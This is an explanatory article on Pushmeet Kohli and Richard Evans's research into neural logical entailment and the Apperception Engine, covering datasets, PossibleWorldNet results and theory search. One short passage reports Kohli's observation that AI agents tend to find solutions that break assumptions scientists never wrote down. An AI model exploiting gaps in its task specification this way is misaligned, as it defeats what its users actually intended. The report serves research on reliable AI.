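# Pushmeet Kohli and Richard Evans on neural logical reasoning and the Apperception Engine

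## Who are Kohli and Evans, and why did they study logic in machine learning?

Pushmeet Kohli and Richard Evans are computer scientists who worked together on two studies of logic in machine learning at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London. *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (Evans, Saxton and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks can tell when one logical formula follows from another. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) presented the Apperception Engine, a program that explains a short sequence of observations by writing rules a person can read. The second paper appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2021.

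### The two researchers

Kohli is Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. According to his Google Research profile, he founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit, which works on biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The unit's best-known system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

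Kohli started out in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that software behaves as intended. He told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that an undergraduate course in India drew him to the field. He then interned with the formal methods group at Microsoft Research, did a doctorate on optimisation in computer vision, and spent about ten years at Microsoft Research. He joined DeepMind in 2017 to work on making machine learning safe and robust, and later took on the science programme as well.

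Evans worked on programs that learn rules during these years. He lists DeepMind and Imperial College London as his affiliations on the Apperception Engine paper.

Evans is the first author of both joint papers. The 2018 paper lists him, David Saxton and Edward Grefenstette as equal contributors, with David Amos and Kohli as the other two authors. Evans is also the corresponding author of the Apperception Engine paper, followed by José Hernández-Orallo, Johannes Welbl, Kohli and Marek Sergot, and the engine's code is in a public repository under Evans's name. Kohli is fourth of five authors on both papers. Their ideas are the joint claims of five people, so they shouldn't be read as Kohli's personal views unless he has stated them elsewhere.

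### Networks, rules and entailment

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. A developer can train one to read handwritten digits without describing what a 7 looks like. The training procedure runs thousands of labelled images through the network, compares each output with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network reads most new digits correctly. What it has learned is stored in the weights, but a person who looks at them won't find anything resembling a definition of a 7.

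A symbolic program consists of explicit rules, such as "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z." Anyone can check this rule, it holds for families of any size, and a system that searches through possible rules can find it from a handful of examples. The field that builds such systems is called inductive logic programming.

Logic also defines exactly when one statement follows from another. Formula A entails formula B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. For example, "p and q" entails "q", whatever p and q stand for. In this simple kind of logic, a situation is a truth assignment, which makes each variable either true or false and corresponds to one row of the truth table. The assignment "q true, r false" makes "q or r" true and "r" false, so "q or r" does not entail "r". Logicians call an assignment that disproves an entailment in this way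 a countermodel. The obvious way to test an entailment is to search the truth table for a countermodel, but the table doubles in size with every extra variable. Ten variables give 1,024 rows, and twenty give more than a million.

A neural network's score on well-built entailment problems gives some indication of how well it handles structure. In the entailment paper, Evans and colleagues point out that the letters in a formula are arbitrary. To judge whether "p and q" entails "q", one needs only the meaning of "and" and the position of each symbol. A network that classifies photographs can rely heavily on colour and texture, but a well-built set of logic problems should offer very few cues of that kind.

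The study compared several network designs to learn about their inductive biases. An inductive bias is what a learning system assumes before it sees data, and it determines how the system generalises. For example, given the sequence 2, 4, 8, a system that assumes each number doubles will continue with 16, while one that assumes the steps grow by two will continue with 14. Both rules fit the data, so the answer depends on the prior assumption. Network designs also carry such assumptions. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image.

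Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In an example from *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017), a neural network receives the pairs January/jan, February/feb and March/mar and writes a one-line program that takes the first three characters and puts them in lower case. An ordinary computer then runs that line on "April" and gets "apr".

### What each approach lacks

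Researchers want such combinations because neural networks and rule learners have different weaknesses. Evans and Grefenstette (2017) describe the trade-off in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*. Neural networks tend to need large amounts of training data, which may be hard to get. Inductive logic programming needs very little, but it handles errors badly and cannot work directly on ambiguous data such as raw pixels. In the family example, if the records wrongly list one grandmother as childless, the correct rule contradicts the data, and a learner that requires a perfect fit has to reject the rule.

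To address this, they made the rule learner trainable like a neural network. They gave candidate rules adjustable weights and tuned them with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. A false record then lowers the correct rule's score slightly without eliminating the rule. The system can also take its input from a neural network that processes pixels. Grefenstette later co-authored the entailment paper, so two of its three lead contributors had already worked on this problem.

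Devlin and colleagues measured the effect of noise. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, infers from a few examples how a user wants to reformat a column of text, using search rules that engineers wrote by hand. On 205 real spreadsheet cases, a hand-built system of this type and a neural network did about equally well when the examples were clean. When the researchers added simulated typing errors, the network still solved 80% of the cases, while the hand-built system solved 6%. The network also needed more training data than the few hundred real cases that existed, so the team generated its training set automatically from random programs.

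The other weakness of rule learners is that they scale poorly. Devlin and colleagues write their programs in a small language that allows about 30 million basic expressions, and a program can string several of them together. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for generating programs, treats the huge number of possible programs as the main obstacle for classical search. One early way around it was DeepCoder (2017), in which a network predicts the functions that the program probably contains so the search can try those first.

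In the Apperception Engine paper, Evans and colleagues concede that logic programs are harder to read when they are long and include concepts the machine invented. They still expect people to understand such a program better than a large table of decimal numbers, which seems likely.

### Kohli on reliable and understandable AI

Discussing reliability in the 2019 interview, Kohli described machine learning as a "translation service" that turns a developer's specification, a statement of the wanted behaviour, into a system that is supposed to behave that way. Examples are only a partial specification. If a machine gives ten correct answers, its developer can't tell from them whether it has grasped the intended behaviour or memorised the answers. Kohli called examples on their own "a very poor form of teaching", and he warned against confusing a high benchmark score with a solution to the underlying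 problem. He also disagreed that safety work is a tax on progress. He compared it to a seat belt, which hardly matters on a drive of one kilometre but matters a good deal on a drive around the world.

Kohli's team describes its methods in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind article that defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. Testing works best with an "adversary", a procedure that searches for the worst input instead of sampling at random. This kind of search found some surprisingly simple 3D mazes on which DeepMind agents failed completely, even though the agents matched people on average at finding their way through mazes. But a search that finds no bugs doesn't prove that there are none. Formal verification tries to cover all the permitted inputs at once. It encloses them in a simple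 geometric shape (say, every image that differs from a given one by at most a tiny amount per pixel), computes an outer limit on what the network can output for anything inside that shape, and compares the limit with the specification. If the limit satisfies the specification, no violation exists. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the limit may be too loose. The team also used such limits during training to produce networks that meet the specification from the start.

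Kohli thinks the harder part comes earlier, in specifying what to verify. "You can only verify what you can specify", he told Wiblin and Harris. Researchers can check a network against a concept if someone can write that concept as an equation, but nobody can do this for most everyday concepts. Entailment can be specified because it has an exact definition, and a machine can compute the right answer to any question about it, at least for formulas of moderate size.

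Kohli (2026) returns to the point in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, where he writes that scientists who use AI agents to generate hypotheses now face a "specification problem". Unless the scientists state the task very precisely, the agents tend to find solutions that break assumptions the scientists never wrote down. In the same essay, he warns that people who come to depend on systems they do not fully understand may accept the answers without enough scrutiny.

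### From equivalent formulas to proof checkers

Kohli had been combining networks with logic and programs before he worked with Evans. Two papers from his Microsoft years appeared in November 2016. In *Learning Continuous Semantic Representations of Symbolic Expressions*, Allamanis, Chanthirasegaran and colleagues (2016), including Kohli, trained a network to represent two formulas by the same list of numbers whenever they are equivalent, meaning that each entails the other. The formula "(a or c) and a" looks quite different from plain "a" but is equivalent to it. Adding "and false" to a long formula barely changes how it looks but makes it false in every situation. Earlier networks tended to group formulas by appearance, and the new design was much better at grouping them by meaning. The four researchers did not expect it to handle arbitrary formulas, since nobody knows an efficient method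 for the general problem. One of the networks compared in the later entailment study used the paper's method for combining the parts of a formula.

The other paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues, 2016), lists Kohli last of its six authors. Parisotto and colleagues objected that networks that learn to carry out a task directly take a lot of computation to train, must be trained separately for each task, and are hard to interpret or verify. They had their network write a program instead. Shown that "William Henry Charles" becomes "Charles, W." and "Michael Johnson" becomes "Johnson, M.", a system of this kind can output a program that joins four pieces of text: everything after the last space, a comma and a space, the first letter, and a full stop. A user can read the program and see whether it is right. The network solved 63% of tasks it had not been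 trained on, and 94% when allowed a hundred candidate programs, but only 38% of 238 real FlashFill tasks.

RobustFill, on which Kohli was again the last of six authors, raised accuracy on its own set of real cases to 92%, against 34% for the best earlier neural system that writes programs. It also explicitly used the fact that a computer can run a proposed program on the user's examples and, if the output is wrong, discard the program and look for another. Devlin and colleagues caution that a program can reproduce all four of the user's examples and still go wrong on a fifth case.

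Kohli also applied his interest in programs to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which Google Research lists among his publications, describes a method that first trains a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searches for a short program that drives nearly the same way. People can read the program, and symbolic methods can verify it.

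Kohli's two papers with Evans differ somewhat from this line of work. The entailment study tested networks on their own, with no program to catch their mistakes. The Apperception Engine has no neural network and uses a general-purpose logic solver for the search. Later systems from Kohli's unit again paired a network with a checker.

In AlphaProof, a language model proposes the steps of a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Proofs that pass become training material for the model. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, the level of a silver medallist. Kohli leads the unit that built AlphaProof, and his publication list includes the 2025 *Nature* paper on the system, whose first author is Thomas Hubert. Lean checks every step of a proof, which is a far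 stronger test than four spreadsheet examples, but it can't check whether the formal statement being proved captures the question somebody meant to ask.

AlphaEvolve applies the idea to algorithms. A language model proposes programs, automatic evaluators score them, and the system develops the better ones further. Google's short biography, *Pushmeet Kohli*, lists AlphaEvolve among his key work, probably more because he led the team than because he designed the system. Kohli reports that on more than fifty open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. He stresses that its solutions are programs people can read, so scientists can inspect and build on them. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano have since worked with his team on further problems, and the results include a new construction for the finite-field Kakeya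 conjecture, a question in geometry.

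## Can a neural network learn to recognise logical entailment?

Evans and colleagues based their 2018 test on propositional logic, which builds formulas from letters and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Because the letters are arbitrary, the test separates logical structure from knowledge of words, whereas entailment between ordinary sentences depends on both. To infer from a crowded outdoor ice rink that there are people at a skating park, a reader has to know that an outdoor rink is a skating park. A network can also learn much about words and still miss the structure. In an earlier experiment that Evans and colleagues cite, every network wrongly classified "A man bit a dog" as entailed by a sentence about a German shepherd biting a man.

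Propositional logic also has a practical advantage because a computer can label the examples. A entails B exactly when "A and not B" can never be true. The researchers gave this formula to MiniSat, a standard program that searches for a truth assignment making a formula true. Any assignment it found was a countermodel to the entailment.

### Removing clues from the data

The simplest way to build such a dataset is to draw random pairs of formulas, A and B, and sort them by whether A entails B. But a network could then beat chance by looking only at the main connective of each formula. "X and Y" is a strong claim, so it entails many others, while "X or Y" is a weak one that follows easily from others. In 50,000 pairs that Evans and colleagues generated this way, "and" was the main connective of A in 35% of the entailments but only 20% of the non-entailments. "Or" was the main connective of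 B in 34% of the entailments and 16% of the non-entailments.

They therefore drew formulas in sets of four, such that A1 entails B1 and A2 entails B2, but A1 does not entail B2 and A2 does not entail B1. Their small example uses the formulas "p" and "not p and not q" as A1 and A2:

| | Entails "p or q" (B1)? | Entails "not q" (B2)? |
|---|---|---|
| "p" (A1) | yes | no |
| "not p and not q" (A2) | no | yes |

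Every formula appears once in an entailment and once in a non-entailment, so a network can't work out the answer from either formula in a pair alone. One clue remains when the two are compared, since B contains on average 1.60 variables that don't occur in A in the non-entailments, against 1.25 in the entailments. To measure how much clues of this kind could help, the researchers trained two simple networks that detect which symbols occur but ignore their order. The better one scored 57.1% on the easy test set and 51.0% on the hard one, compared with 50% for guessing.

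The training set has 100,000 pairs, with one to ten connectives per formula. The easy test set has 5,000 pairs with formulas of about the same size. The hard set also has 5,000 pairs, but its formulas have 15 to 20 connectives. A "big" set goes up to 30 connectives, and a "massive" set of 2,230 pairs combines long formulas with many variables. An average truth table has 81 rows in the easy set, 184 in the hard set, about 3,300 in the big set and about 850,000 in the massive set. For the massive set, the researchers produced non-entailments by altering B in a true entailment until it no longer followed. They also removed any test problem that was a training problem with different letters.

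### How PossibleWorldNet works

The network that Evans and colleagues designed for the task, PossibleWorldNet, follows the definition of entailment. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A entails B if the value of A is less than or equal to the value of B in every row of the truth table. Only a countermodel, with A at 1 and B at 0, breaks this rule. To turn the rule into a calculation, give each row a factor of 1 if the rule holds there and 0 if it fails, then multiply the factors. For "p or q" against "q", the table looks like this:

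| p | q | A: "p or q" | B: "q" | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is a countermodel, so its factor is 0 and the whole product is 0. In the other direction, from "q" to "p or q", all four factors are 1, so the product is 1.

Training can't improve this calculation directly. It works by small adjustments, and a factor that jumps between 0 and 1 gives no indication of which adjustment would help. Evans and colleagues replaced each part with a smooth version that a network can learn:

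1. The network draws up to 256 lists of random numbers. Each list is a "world" and takes the place of a row in the truth table.
2. Each letter has its own learned weights, which convert the world's list into a new list that serves as the letter's value in that world.
3. Each connective has its own learned weights too. They combine the lists for the parts of a formula into a list for the whole. Working upwards from the letters, the network arrives at one list for A and one for B.
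4. A learned comparison, f, takes these two lists and returns a number between 0 and 1. It replaces "less than or equal".

The output is the product over all n worlds:

P(A entails B) = f(a₁, b₁) × f(a₂, b₂) × … × f(aₙ, bₙ)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the lists for A and B in the first world, and so on. The network rejects an entailment if even one factor is near zero, and accepts it only if every factor is very close to 1, since 256 factors of 0.99 multiply to less than 0.08.

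The network learns everything about the connectives from the correct answers in the training set, without being given truth tables or definitions of "and" or "not". Its designers did supply the overall plan of evaluating both formulas in many worlds and multiplying the results. They also supplied each formula's parse tree, which shows which connective applies to which parts. The network uses the same weights in every world, so extra worlds don't require more weights.

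### Results

Evans and colleagues compared PossibleWorldNet with several standard designs. An LSTM reads symbols one at a time and updates a memory as it goes, and a TreeLSTM does the same along the parse tree. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the networks:

| Network | Given the parse tree? | Easy | Hard | Massive |
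|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no | 56.8 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| LSTM encoder | no | 68.3 | 58.1 | 52.7 |
| TreeLSTM | yes | 77.8 | 74.2 | 59.3 |
| PossibleWorldNet | yes | 98.6 | 96.7 | 73.4 |

In the text of their paper, Evans and colleagues give PossibleWorldNet 99.3% on the easy set and 97.3% on the hard set, but the figures above come from their results table, which later papers also use.

The networks with a parse tree did better than those without one, and the advantage grew on the hard set. A convolutional network scored 59.7% on the easy set and 52.6% on the hard one. Evans and colleagues think its inductive bias suits images but not logic. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but a "not" at the start of a formula can apply to something at the far end. PossibleWorldNet scored 96% on 100 problems from logic textbooks.

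The networks also had to be trained to treat letters as arbitrary. Randomly swapping the letters in each training example raised the tree-based networks' accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points.

A design that scores low may still be able to do the task. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test is fair only if the training data contain enough information to settle the answers. The 2018 data were evidently sufficient for PossibleWorldNet, which learned from the same 100,000 pairs as the other networks. A network with less built in may need more examples. But when Geiger and colleagues built provably sufficient training sets for sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "no", the standard designs still failed. Only networks designed for that task did well, and even they made mistakes.

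### Did the network learn to check rows at random?

PossibleWorldNet uses at most 256 worlds, far fewer than the 850,000 rows of an average truth table in the massive set. Evans and colleagues wondered whether it had learned to treat its random lists as truth assignments. They compared it with a simple procedure that draws rows of the truth table at random and rejects the entailment if any of them is a countermodel. They report that this procedure scored 75.9% on the hard set with 32 rows, 86.5% with 64, 93.4% with 128 and 97.2% with 256.

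It isn't clear what these percentages measure, because Evans and colleagues describe them both as an estimate of accuracy and as the chance of finding a countermodel. Only non-entailments have countermodels, so on the second reading 97.2% is the success rate on non-entailments alone. The procedure never rejects a true entailment, and true entailments are half the data, so its overall accuracy would then be halfway between 97.2% and 100%, or 98.6%. On either reading, random checking does at least as well as the network's 96.7%.

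This makes it plausible that the network learned something close to random truth-table checking, as does the steady fall in its error rate as the researchers added worlds. But the evidence is indirect, because they compared scores and did not trace what the network computes. Random checking also succeeds fairly easily on the hard set, since 256 draws are more than the average number of truth-table rows.

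Random checking works as long as countermodels are common. If one assignment in a hundred is a countermodel, 256 random draws will miss them all about 8% of the time. If only one in ten thousand is, the draws will miss them all about 97% of the time. This would explain the drop to 73.4% on the massive set. In *Top-Down Neural Model for Formulae*, Chvalovský (2019) also finds that PossibleWorldNet performs about as well as random checking on that set.

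Chvalovský designed a network that works in the opposite direction. It assumes the whole formula is false, passes this assumption down the parse tree, and checks whether the truth values required of each letter are compatible. For example, if "if p then q" is false, then p must be true and q false. The network ignores the letters' names and uses only which ones are the same. It scored 83.6% on the massive set, ten points above PossibleWorldNet, but only about 84% on the hard set.

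In *Directed Graph Networks for Logical Entailment*, Rawson and Reger (2020) raised the score on the massive test set to 89.2% with a network that merges repeated parts of a formula and passes information both up and down it. PossibleWorldNet still had the best results on the hard and big sets. Sampling seems hard to beat on medium-sized problems, but a network that makes better use of the formula's structure seems to do better on larger ones.

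### What "understand" can mean here

If PossibleWorldNet does check random rows, there is a reasonable case that it understands entailment to some extent. One formula entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, and a student who fills in truth tables is applying that definition correctly. The network learned to use its random numbers this way from right and wrong answers alone. However, its designers had already built in the many worlds and the product. It also can't reason about where a countermodel would have to be, as MiniSat does by working out what each choice forces. It seems more natural to say that the network approximates the definition well than that it grasps why one formula follows from another.

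Another way to test understanding is to ask for a countermodel. Suppose that everything that is F is also G, and that a is G. It does not follow that a is F, and one can show this with a countermodel containing two objects, where both are G, only the first is F, and a is the second. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, tested language models on both picking valid conclusions and building countermodels. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the right conclusions 86.3% of the time but built a correct countermodel in only 10.0% of cases. OpenAI's o3, which writes out long working before it answers, scored 98.8% and 98.7%. So a model's high score on picking conclusions does not show that it can build countermodels. Rabern and colleagues add that their tests measure behaviour, and that how o3 reaches its answers remains an open question.

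### Other logics and ordinary language

Evans and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that their design should work for other logics and even for natural language, because entailment means evaluating two sentences in many worlds and combining the results. Rawson and Reger doubt that the design would carry over to problems without a finite number of possible worlds, such as those in first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there is" and allows infinitely many worlds. Their own network, which does not use possible worlds, reached 98.3% on first-order problems that they generated, though they warn that the problems are small and may contain clues.

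In *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, Mul and Zuidema (2019) found that networks without a parse tree scored about as well as tree-shaped ones. They used an artificial language with sentences such as "all Germans love all Romans" and trained networks to identify which of seven logical relations held between two sentences. An LSTM scored 94.6% and a GRU, a related design, scored 96.0%, compared with 94.1% for the best tree-shaped network. The sentences have only five to nine words in a fixed order, so there is much less structure to work out, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the 2018 result.

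The networks also generalised unevenly to new sentence lengths. After training on sentences of five, seven and eight words, the GRU scored 90.4% on sentences of six and nine words. When Mul and Zuidema trained the networks on sentences of five to seven words and tested them on sentences of eight and nine, every network did poorly.

More expressive logics also seem to take more training to learn. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) measured how many training steps a language model needs to reach 90% accuracy as the reasoning gets deeper. The number of steps grew as a power of the depth, and the exponent was higher for more expressive logics, which ranged from "if … then" alone to rules with "for all".

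### Transformers and language models since 2018

The Transformer that scored near chance in 2018 was a small network trained from random weights on only the 100,000 training pairs. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, also trained small Transformers from scratch, but on 800,000 formulas and the different task of finding a truth assignment that makes a formula true. The networks succeeded 94% of the time, though the task is easier than it sounds because about half of all complete assignments satisfy an average formula in the set.

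Langedijk and colleagues then removed certain combinations of connectives from the training data. A Transformer that had never seen "not" applied to an "or" failed on "not (a or b)", although it handled both connectives well elsewhere. It had apparently learned a separate "not" for each connective. The other designs they tried failed on this formula too.

Large language models approach logic problems differently because they can write out intermediate steps. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), GPT-5 and o3 each solved a problem with 12 variables and 52 conditions by carrying out a textbook search procedure in writing. They set a variable, worked out what followed, and continued until every condition held, which is much closer to what MiniSat does than to random checking.

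The written search gets longer as problems grow, and accuracy falls. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested twelve models on whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that it can be true. MiniSat answered the same question for the 2018 dataset. They used matched pairs, in which a small edit makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. Like the sets of four in 2018, the pairs stop a model from scoring well with a shortcut, such as always giving the same answer. Most of the models tended to answer "satisfiable" whatever the formula. Doing so every time scores zero, while guessing at random scores 25%. GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables. With 50 variables it got 35%, and only about a fifth of the runs finished in time.

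Problem size affects accuracy even when the logic is simple. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models contradictory chains of "if … then" statements, which lead from a claim to its opposite and back again. An ordinary program finds such a loop very quickly. When the researchers lengthened the problems from 5 conditions to 100, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91.7% to 40.0%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 100% to 76.7%. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the results are better evidence of how accuracy declines with problem size than of where the limit is now.

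Ordinary language adds a further difficulty, because people don't always reason according to formal logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models match everyday reasoning almost perfectly where it agrees with formal logic, but much less well where the two differ.

The strongest evidence of what networks can now do in formal logic comes from mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With that exponent, multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no fewer. The paper includes a formalisation of the exponent in Lean, a proof-checking language that AlphaProof also uses and whose logic is far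 richer than propositional logic.

A system can produce such a proof and still make mistakes on a random formula with 50 variables. A random formula often has no short argument that settles it, so a model has to search through many cases without error. A mathematical proof can be long, but it usually relies on ideas that rule out most cases at once. A system that works with Lean can also try again when the checker rejects a step, whereas the networks of 2018 had to answer each problem in a single pass.

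## How does the Apperception Engine make sense of a sequence of observations?

Unlike the networks in the 2018 study, the Apperception Engine has no labelled examples to learn from. It works from a single short sequence of sensor readings. Evans and colleagues think that making sense of such a sequence means having a theory of what produces the readings, whereas machine learning researchers often treat it as learning to predict the next reading from the earlier ones. For Evans and colleagues, good predictions follow from the theory, as does the ability to work out what happened before the readings began and to fill in readings missing from the middle.

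Under Kohli and Evans's definition, a theory makes sense of a sequence if it explains the sequence and is unified, which means that its parts fit together in four specific ways. They assume that making sense of a sequence requires an explicit theory, so they won't persuade a reader who thinks it requires only accurate prediction. But the definition is exact enough for a computer to search for theories that satisfy it.

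### What a theory contains

The paper's main example has two sensors, a and b, each either on or off. These are their readings over ten steps, with a question mark for each missing one:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

A theory of this sequence has four parts:

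- The type signature lists the types of object, the objects themselves, and the predicates, which are the properties and relations that objects can have.
- The starting facts, such as "a is on", hold at step 1.
- The rules derive further facts.
- The constraints say which facts exclude each other, as in "every sensor is either on or off, but not both".

Rules are either static or causal. A static rule applies within a single step, as in "if X is in a white cell, X is off". A causal rule leads from one step to the next, as in "if X is on, X is off at the next step". Rules contain only variables such as X and Y and can't name a particular object such as sensor a, which pushes theories towards general laws.

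A theory can be run like a program to produce a sequence of states, called its trace. The starting facts and the static rules give the state at step 1, the causal rules and static rules then give the state at step 2, and so on. Under the frame axiom, a fact stays true until something incompatible with it becomes true. The constraints determine what is incompatible. For example, a lamp that is on stays on unless a rule turns it off, so the theory doesn't need a rule to keep it on. Without any constraints, no fact would ever stop being true.

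A theory explains a sequence if every reading appears in the trace at the right step. The trace usually contains other facts too, which fill gaps in the readings.

### Three theories of the same readings

Evans and colleagues work through three quite different theories of the two-sensor sequence. The cheapest posits a third sensor, c, that no reading mentions. Such an unobserved thing is a latent object. The three sensors form a ring, with b to the right of a, c to the right of b, and a to the right of c. At step 1, a and b are on and c is off. Two causal rules do the rest:

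- If Y is to the right of X and X is on, Y is on at the next step.
- If Y is to the right of X and X is off, Y is off at the next step.

Each sensor therefore passes its value to its right-hand neighbour. At step 2, a takes over c's "off", while b and c are on. At step 3, the "off" reaches b, and a and c are on. At step 4, it returns to c, so the state is the same as at step 1 and the pattern starts again. The frame axiom keeps the ring in place throughout, since no rule changes who is next to whom. This is the full trace, with the missing readings of a and b in bold:

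| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | **on** | off | on | on | **off** | on | on | off | on | **on** |
| b | **on** | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | **off** | **on** |
| c | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |

The trace matches every reading in the original table. It also gives the values at step 1 (before the readings begin), fills the two gaps at steps 5 and 9, and predicts step 10.

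The cost of a theory is the number of starting facts plus the number of atoms in its rules, where an atom is a simple statement such as "X is on". The ring theory has six starting facts, three for the sensors' values and three for their positions. Each of its two rules has three atoms, two conditions and a conclusion, so the total cost is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12.

Another theory has no extra sensor and gives a and b hidden states. Each sensor cycles through states 1, 2 and 3, and is on in states 1 and 2 and off in state 3. The sensors differ only in their starting state, which is 2 for a and 1 for b. This theory needs four starting facts and six rules of two atoms each, a total of 16 atoms. In the remaining theory, the sensors move around a ring of two black cells and one white cell. Both sensors shift by one cell at every step, and a sensor is on whenever its cell is black. This theory needs eight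 starting facts and three rules of three atoms each, a total of 17 atoms.

The three theories describe very different worlds, but they agree on every reading of a and b, however long the sequence continues, so more data from these two sensors could not decide between them. Only their cost separates them, which Evans and colleagues measure by counting facts and rules but not objects, predicates or constraints. Positing sensor c therefore adds to a theory's cost only through the three starting facts that mention it.

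### The four unity conditions

A theory that explains the readings must also meet four conditions:

- Spatial unity: at every step, a chain of relations connects any two objects.
- Conceptual unity: every predicate appears in some constraint.
- Static unity: every state obeys all the constraints and static rules.
- Temporal unity: causal rules link each state to the next.

Any relation between two objects counts as "spatial" here. In the hidden-state theory, a and b are otherwise unrelated, so the theory includes a relation between them just to meet this condition. Two of the theory's four starting facts state this relation, which has no effect on any reading.

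Conceptual unity puts predicates into groups of alternatives, such as "on" and "off". Every sensor must have one of the two values at each step, so a theory can't leave a value missing. A new value also replaces the old one, so the frame axiom works properly.

Temporal unity holds automatically because the definition of a trace applies every causal rule. It also applies every static rule, which satisfies half of static unity. The engine has to check only the constraints, the connections between objects, and the grouping of predicates. In principle it would have to check an infinite trace, but every trace eventually repeats because there are finitely many possible states and each one determines the next. In practice, the program computes the trace only for the length of the sequence.

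### How a theory can cheat

Along with the readings, the user gives the engine a type signature and constraints on the predicates that appear in the readings, such as "every sensor is either on or off". Without such constraints, there is a trivial solution. Suppose one sensor alternates between on and off for six steps. A theory with no rules can start with the sensor both on and off. Both facts persist forever, so every reading appears in the trace. The theory can satisfy conceptual unity by including two dummy predicates, p and q, with p as the alternative to "on" and q as the alternative to "off". This theory meets every condition but doesn't usefully explain the readings.

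Even with proper constraints, a theory can meet all four conditions by memorising. Evans and colleagues prove that every task has at least one unified theory, and their proof builds one that works like a list. For a sensor that alternates over seven steps, this theory has seven hidden states, one per step. Six causal rules lead from each state to the next, and seven static rules specify whether the sensor is on or off in each. They call the result "degenerate and unilluminating". By their measure, it has a cost of 28, while a theory with two rules, "if on, then off next" and "if off, then on next", has a cost of 5. The two-rule theory predicts that the sensor will keep alternating, but the memorising theory has no rule for what follows the seventh state, so the frame axiom keeps the sensor on for ever. Both theories satisfy the unity conditions, and the preference for low cost selects the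 two-rule theory, which captures the pattern.

### How the engine searches

The Apperception Engine searches for the simplest theory that makes sense of the readings. There are infinitely many candidates, so the engine divides them into finite batches. It starts from a template, which fixes the available types, objects, predicates and variables and limits the number and length of the rules. It then works through increasingly complex templates, each of which might add a variable, a predicate or an object.

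For each template, the engine writes the search as an answer set program. In answer set programming, the user describes what counts as a solution in logical rules, and a general solver finds one. The program contains the readings, instructions for running any candidate theory, the unity conditions and a measure of a theory's complexity. The solver, clingo, chooses the starting facts, rules and constraints together and returns the simplest combination that works. This is harder than ordinary deduction, which derives consequences from known facts and rules, because the solver is given only some of the consequences and must find both the facts and the rules.

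The engine keeps searching after it finds a theory that works, since a more complex template sometimes allows a simpler theory. It stores the simplest theory so far and continues until it runs out of time. Its answer is therefore the simplest theory it found with the templates it tried, which may not be the simplest overall.

In one run on the two-sensor sequence, the engine first found a version of the hidden-state theory with only two hidden states. It later invented a third sensor and arranged the three in a ring. Both theories score 15 on the paper's cost measure. This run's starting template included a "grid" that every sensor had to belong to. The grid connects the sensors, which helps the hidden-state theory meet the condition of spatial unity. The ring already connects its sensors, so the grid only adds three facts to that theory and raises its score. The choice of template can therefore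 remove the advantage of a latent object such as the third sensor.

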